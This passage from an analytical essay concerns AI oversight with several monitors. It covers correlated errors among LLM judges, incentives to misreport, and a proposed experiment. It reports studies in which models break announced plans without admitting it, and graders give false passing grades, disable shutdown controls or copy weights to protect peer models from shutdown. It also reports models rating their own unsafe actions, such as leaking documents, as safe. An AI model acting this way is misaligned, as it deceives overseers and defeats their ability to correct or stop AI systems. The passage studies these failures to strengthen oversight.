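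Without a bias, a sender learns to report almost truthfully. With a bias, the result depends on how the receiver adapts. A sender and receiver that learn together settle on reports that give only an interval, while a sender whose receiver adapts at once keeps exaggerating in new ways. The language models' constant offset resembles neither outcome, and further training on the receiver's responses could well replace it.

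These results all concern a single sender. No published experiment seems to have trained two or more senders that observe the same state and report to one receiver, which is the case that matters to an overseer of A, B and C. Condorelli and Furlan suggest that future work study senders with different biases.

### Language-model agents that announce their plans

Several studies from 2026 measure honesty in games between language-model agents. The agents mostly talk about what they plan to do rather than facts they have observed, so the results apply only indirectly to monitors.

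In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models publicly announce an action in one-shot games and then choose in private. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios. Most models that did this never mentioned in their answers that they were breaking a promise, so an overseer who looks for an admission in a monitor's written reasoning may not find one.

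A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), followed three models through ten rounds of six games. The agents wrote a private plan before each announcement, which shows whether they intended to break their word. When they departed from an announcement, they had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of the departures were already in the private plan. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another. A monitor's good record on one kind of task may therefore be weak evidence that it will be honest on another kind with different stakes.

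The models also disagreed about whether announcements were binding, which gave some models higher payoffs than others from the first round on. A panel of monitors built on different models might have the same problem if its members exchange readings before they report.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that in a simulated struggle over natural resources, 44% of agents' stated intentions were false even when they had no permission to lie, and 65% were false when they had it. Most of the lies were bluffs or misdirection, and hardly any were promises of peace followed by an attack. Some of the statements counted as false could be changes of mind, since the study compares each statement with what the agent did on its next turn.

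Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, examined 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid exposure. The impostors mostly equivocated rather than lied outright, and they equivocated more under social pressure, although it rarely helped them win. This is closer to the vagueness that Crawford and Sobel predict than anything the models did unprompted in the benchmark. The settings differ in that an impostor who tells the truth loses the game, while a biased advisor who states θ + b may be only slightly worse off. Players also argue in ordinary sentences, which leave more room for evasion than a number does. But the rules of Among Us require impostors to deceive, so the result shows how models play a deceptive role, not how readily they adopt one.

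A false message can still be informative if it is false in a regular way. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) measured how much a message revealed about an agent's next choice between cooperating and defecting, where the maximum is 1 bit. Messages from agents with two of the personas carried about 0.5 bits. Those from a deceptive persona carried only 0.02, because it made false promises in 89% of the rounds in which it then defected and 75% of those in which it cooperated. A receiver can correct for a constant error of 0.12, but she couldn't correct for these lies because they hardly varied with what the agent was about to do.

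### Graders that protect the model they grade

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter and colleagues (2026), tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that all of them sometimes acted to protect another AI model from being shut down. In two of the scenarios, the model had to grade the other one, which makes it a monitor in the sense used here, and nobody gave it a reason to misreport.

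*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes two scenarios. In one, the grader receives a spreadsheet of another agent's monthly revenue and costs and must grade the agent from A to C. The agent lost money, so the correct grade is a C, which leads to shutdown under the company's rules. In the other, the grader scores 20 of the agent's outputs, and company policy is to shut down any agent whose average falls below a threshold, such as 80%. The researchers chose outputs that deserve a failing score. In one version, the outputs are answers to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, which can be scored objectively.

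The grader also reads a memory file about its past dealings with the agent in trust games unrelated to the grading. The file summarizes these dealings as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The grader has no instructions to protect anyone.

According to Potter and colleagues, models protected even uncooperative peers, and protected cooperative ones more. The highest rate was 99%, but that is the maximum across a set of behaviours that includes disabling shutdown controls and copying model weights to other servers, so it isn't a rate of false grading. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, which reports a replication with five of the eight models, explains that the false-grading rates are differences from a baseline, because a model can also give a wrong score by mistake.

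The replication confirmed that graders favoured their peers, and mostly confirmed that they did so more when the past relationship was better. It couldn't confirm the size of the effect. Results for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got results that differed from their published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup. Overseers may therefore have to remeasure a monitor's leniency whenever the developer changes the model behind the service.

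The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The graders were about as lenient towards the person as towards the AI. This counts against the idea that AI models are loyal to other AIs, at least in these four models. They may instead avoid giving scores that would harm someone they have been told about. In that case, the bias depends on what the overseer plans to do with the score, and she might reduce it by not telling the monitors, for example, that a score of 0.8 will shut the agent down.

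The scenarios are artificial, and someone could object that they practically invite the behaviour. The memory file contains little besides the relationship, and the company policy states that a low score means shutdown. A model might take this as a story in which it is supposed to save its colleague, or recognize it as a test. The objection is a good reason not to apply the rates to real monitoring, but a weaker reason to dismiss the direction of the effect, because a monitor in a real company could also find notes about past work with an agent and know the consequences of a bad report.

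### Monitors that rate their own actions

A monitor can also be too lenient when it stands to gain nothing and nobody is at risk. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026) asked ten models to rate how correct or how risky an action was, usually from 0 to 10, and varied only where the action appeared in the conversation. It appeared either in a user's message in a new conversation (the neutral format) or as something the model itself had just done, in its previous turn or earlier in the same answer.

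The models rated the same actions as safer and more correct when the actions appeared to be their own. In one test, researchers hid comments in a code repository that induced the models to write insecure code, then asked them whether to approve the resulting changes. The models were five times as likely to approve the changes when reviewing their own earlier turn or answer as when the changes appeared in the neutral format. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral format, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

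The bias also made the ratings less useful for telling good work from bad. GPT-5 wrote fixes for software bugs, and tests showed which ones worked. Khullar and colleagues calculated the chance that the monitor would rate a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen faulty one. When GPT-5 rated its own fixes, this chance was 0.99 in the neutral format, but fell to 0.92 when the fix was in GPT-5's previous turn and to 0.89 when it was in the same answer as the rating. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the last two formats, the chance stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a monitor only on another model's work could therefore miss the problem.

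Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point. It mattered more whether the action appeared in one of the model's own turns, especially if the model had actually produced it. More reasoning didn't reliably help.

Some objections to the other studies don't apply to this evidence, because the prompts state no payoffs and the right answers in the bug-fixing test are known. But the tests were short, and Khullar and colleagues don't know how large the effect would be in a long working session. They also think the models probably weren't covering for themselves deliberately, though the overseer gets the same false reassurance either way.

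A, B and C should largely escape this bias if they read the agent's transcript as a document in a new conversation, even if they are copies of the agent. If an overseer saves money by asking the agent itself for a risk score at the end of its session, the bias would remain. The agent and a fresh copy could give scores several points apart even when the text they judge is identical word for word.

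### The experiment that is still missing

No study appears to have given several monitors identical inputs and varied what each stands to gain. Hasani Balyani and colleagues varied the payoffs but used one sender at a time, and the graders in the shutdown scenarios also worked alone. In Qiu and colleagues' peer prediction tests, several models answered the same questions, but the deceptive models were told to deceive rather than given an incentive to. The central claim for replicated monitors, that they keep each other truthful, is therefore untested for AI models.

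A suitable experiment wouldn't be difficult to run:

1. Prepare 200 agent transcripts whose risk is known because the researchers planted the harmful acts, or left them out.
2. Assemble three kinds of panel, each with three monitors: copies of one model, models from three developers, and versions of one model that the researchers have fine-tuned separately.
3. Have every monitor score every transcript with nothing at stake. The difference between this score and its later ones separates misreporting from misreading.
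4. Assign biases in five arrangements: none, −0.1 for all, −0.3 for all, −0.3 for one monitor only, and a mixture of −0.2, 0 and 0.2.
5. Tell the monitors how the overseer will turn their scores into a restriction, and vary her rule.

With four rules, this experiment takes 36,000 reports, slightly fewer than Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected. The researchers should run it once with the biases stated in the prompt and once with the biases trained into the models, for example through a reward that penalizes restriction. Comparing the two would show whether stated payoffs are a fair substitute for learned ones.

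We have to choose the rules so that different explanations predict different scores. Suppose θ = 0.8 and all three monitors have b = −0.3.

| Overseer's rule | Monitor that expects the other two to be truthful | Copies that choose the best joint report | Monitors that just add their bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median | Any score, since none changes the result | 0.5 | 0.5 |
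| Shut the agent down unless all scores agree | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the scores, plus 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Under the first three rules, the overseer can't tell copies that coordinate a lie from monitors that add their bias out of habit. The fourth rule separates them, because only monitors that take the rule into account will lower their scores by another 0.1. The difference matters because she can correct for a habit but not for a strategy that adjusts to her correction.

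Another version could let the monitors exchange readings before they report, to test whether they are truthful to each other even when they mislead the overseer.

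## What agreement proves when honest monitors make the same mistakes

Premise 5 is that truthful reports are correct when they agree. This would still be in doubt even if the missing experiment showed that every monitor reports exactly what it finds, because several honest monitors can misread a transcript in the same way. The more often that happens, the less their agreement proves.

### Three reports of "safe"

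Suppose that 10% of transcripts are unsafe, and that each monitor correctly labels 90% of the safe transcripts and 90% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 transcripts, 100 are unsafe, and a single monitor labels 10 of those as safe. It also labels 810 of the 900 safe transcripts as safe. So the chance that a transcript labeled safe is unsafe is 10/820, or about 1.2%.

If three monitors make independent errors, all three miss an unsafe transcript with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and all three clear a safe one with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. After three reports of "safe", the chance of danger is

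(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.729) ≈ 0.015%.

If the three monitors are copies that always agree, the chance of danger stays at 1.2%, because the second and third reports only repeat the first. The overseer sees the same three honest reports in both cases, but the danger is 80 times as likely with the copies.

Most panels fall between identical copies and fully independent monitors. Suppose that three monitors respond as copies would on a random 10% of transcripts and err independently on the rest. Even with this small amount of shared error, three reports of "safe" leave a 0.16% chance of danger, ten times the figure for independent monitors.

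### The effective number of monitors

The usual measure of shared error is ρ, the correlation between two monitors' mistakes. Each monitor has a list with a 1 for every transcript it gets wrong and a 0 for every transcript it gets right, and ρ is the correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if the monitors err on exactly the same transcripts and 0 if one monitor's mistakes don't help predict the other's. If monitors A and B each err on 10% of transcripts and ρ is 0.6, B is wrong on 64% of the transcripts that A gets wrong, compared with 10% if ρ were 0.

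Agreement between monitors is a poor substitute for ρ. Two independent monitors that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of transcripts, mostly because both are right.

If every pair among n monitors has the same ρ, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent monitors. Five monitors with ρ = 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more helps very little, since the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here.

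The formula comes from comparing the precision of two averages. If each monitor's error has variance v, the average of n reports has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while the average of m independent reports has an error variance of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied information sources in general in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and also found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

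The formula assumes that all monitors are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the overseer gives each report the same weight. It also leaves out any constant error that the monitors share, which averaging can't remove.

The effective number of monitors also overstates how reliable unanimous verdicts are. In the example where the monitors act as copies on 10% of transcripts, ρ is 0.1, so the three monitors count as 2.5. But 2.5 independent monitors would leave a danger of about 0.05%, and these three leave 0.16%. Occasional shared mistakes have little effect on an average, but they cause almost all wrong unanimous verdicts.

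### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the second covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33% and 13%.

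Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company. An overseer who picks the most accurate monitors from several companies may therefore be picking monitors that make the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

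Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model's answers were more accurate. A monitor that resembles the agent it reviews may accept the agent's mistakes because it would have made them too. If the agent wrongly considers copying the access keys routine, the monitor may too.

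If monitors can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", any two that are wrong about the same transcript will agree, so it matters how often their errors fall on the same transcripts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine judges from seven model families. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct.

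The average ρ was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The nine were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

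Using judges from different families barely helped. Pairs from the same family had a ρ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The pair with the highest ρ, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average ρ to 0.46.

The ambiguity of many of these sentence pairs probably explains part of the result, since the judges may have shared a reasonable reading that most people did not choose. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. Human labels were more independent, with ten equivalent to 5.8 independent ones on the full set. This fits with Mueller's finding that the errors of AI paper reviewers are more correlated than those of human reviewers.

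In *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026), the task is closer to a monitor's, because the judges had to decide whether to accept a claim. Zhou and Lin made true statements false by changing a number or a name. Three small models (from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families) judged the claims without reference material. Among the false claims that GPT-4o could recognise as false, all three judges accepted 15.9% of those with a changed number, about 3 times as many as independent errors would produce. All three accepted only 3.1% of those with a changed name, but this was 18 times as many as independent errors would produce.

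Larger judges didn't avoid shared mistakes. Of 190 false scientific claims, the three small judges unanimously accepted 10, while a panel of larger models from the same three families unanimously accepted 21.

A common way to save effort is to check only the cases where judges disagree. In the tests with changed numbers, the majority of the small panel accepted 42.7% of false claims. Giving the judges a trusted reference whenever they disagreed cut this rate to 20.1%, and the remaining errors were all unanimous. Giving them the reference for every claim they had accepted cut the rate to zero. An overseer who reads a transcript only when her monitors disagree will not catch the dangers that all of them missed.

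Most models in these studies are older than today's leading ones, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But the trend Goel and colleagues found suggests newer models could be more alike, and a recent result gives no sign of improvement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

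### Independently written programs

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions on identical inputs and adopts the majority output. Majority voting should make failures extremely rare if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the classic test of that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

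Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. They don't think the specification caused the shared faults.

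Supporters of the method argued that more disciplined development would have prevented most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson reply that a NASA-led group used a development process closely related to one of the supporters' own and still found dependent failures. They also stress that they never concluded that voting is useless. In their experiment, groups of three programs failed 0.004% of the time on average, compared with 0.07% for single programs.

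AI coding agents give much the same result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed together on 429 of them, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

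Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that one program made alone but kept those that two of the three shared. An overseer can expect a vote among honest monitors to do the same.

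### Identical or different inputs

Monitors that never misread a transcript can still all be wrong if the transcript is misleading. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as a jury of competent members grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the shared evidence isn't misleading. Their 2002 working paper gives the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. Jurors who see only the hair will reach the same wrong verdict, however careful or numerous they are.

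Suppose that in 4% of unsafe cases the agent caused the harm through a tool that leaves no trace in the transcript. Monitors that read the transcript perfectly would still call those cases safe. Even if they made no other mistakes, a case they all called safe would have a 0.004/0.904, or about 0.44%, chance of being unsafe, however many monitors the overseer ran. This is almost 30 times the 0.015% chance with three independent monitors.

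The overseer needs other evidence to get below that limit. She could give A the transcript, B the network traffic log and C a list of changed files. A gap in the transcript would then mislead only A. The monitors' errors should be less correlated, so their agreement should be stronger evidence, although none of the studies above compared monitors in this way.

The drawback of giving monitors different inputs is that disagreement proves less. If A reports that the agent copied the access keys and B reports that nothing left the company's network, both may be right. When the inputs are identical, opposite verdicts on the same question mean that at least one monitor is wrong or lying.

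The table shows this trade-off when 10% of cases are unsafe and two monitors are each right 90% of the time. In the last column, B secretly reverses a random 2% of its verdicts while A stays honest.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Danger after two honest "safe" reports | How often honest monitors disagree | Share of disagreements caused by B's lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14% | 18% | 9% |
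| 0.6 | 0.82% | 7.2% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 1.12% | 1.8% | 53% |

As the correlation between honest monitors' errors (ρ) rises, agreement that nothing is wrong becomes weaker evidence that this is true, while disagreement becomes stronger evidence that a monitor is lying. Copies of the same model have the highest ρ, but they are also the most likely to lie together. Giving monitors identical inputs therefore exposes a lone liar best when they interpret those inputs similarly but have separate motives.

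Identical inputs suit an overseer who mainly fears that one monitor is faulty or dishonest, and who can act on every disagreement without causing much disruption. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems of this kind. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, because the crew could land safely without it. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. If pausing an agent causes little disruption, an overseer can pause it whenever the monitors disagree.

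Giving the monitors different inputs is better if the overseer mainly fears that a record is incomplete or misleading, or if she wants to act on their agreement without checking it. She then needs a way to resolve honest disagreements, and unequal evidence can itself give monitors a reason to misreport.

She can also combine the two approaches by having two monitors read the transcript and two read the network record. A disagreement within a pair points to an error or a lie, while a disagreement between the pairs suggests the records conflict. This takes four reports instead of two.

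Better shared evidence can sometimes help more than extra readers. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three judges a trusted reference for each altered claim, the unanimous mistakes disappeared. But in one test, where the false claims contradicted themselves, the references made the panel less accurate. It accepted 1.3% of these claims when it had no references and 13.8% when it had them, possibly because the judges compared each claim with the reference and paid less attention to the claim's logic.

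### What different models add to the same input

Different models that read the same transcript can correct each other's individual misreadings, but they can't supply evidence that the transcript lacks. How much they correct depends on the task. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging results. A Qwen model wrote 12 solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems, and its most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. Four different models also solved each problem once, and using their majority answer to choose among Qwen's solutions raised accuracy to 56.7%.

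The panel did well because its members' wrong answers to open-ended problems rarely matched. The four members never all gave the same wrong answer to these problems, but they did so 3% of the time on graduate-level science questions with four options and 14.3% of the time on a broad test where most questions have ten. On the science questions, the panel beat the single model by only 2.6 points, which could be chance.

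When monitors can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", any two that get the same case wrong give the same answer. An overseer could probably learn more from agreement by asking each monitor to state what the agent did with the access keys and in which messages, because two monitors that misread the transcript independently are unlikely to give the same false account.

Models from different developers don't necessarily make different mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), all the models judged claims using the same fixed evidence. The errors of a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge were more alike than those of two Qwen judges of different sizes. It did help to pair a model that was reluctant to commit to a verdict with a more decisive one.

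The overseer therefore has to measure ρ on transcripts whose risk she already knows. In Kohli's tests, the estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 items, but his judges were wrong on roughly a third of them, an average of about 65 errors per judge. A monitor that is wrong 10% of the time would need about 650 transcripts to make that many errors. If the overseer wants to know how often her monitors miss the same dangers, all 650 have to be unsafe, so she will probably have to plant most of the dangers herself.
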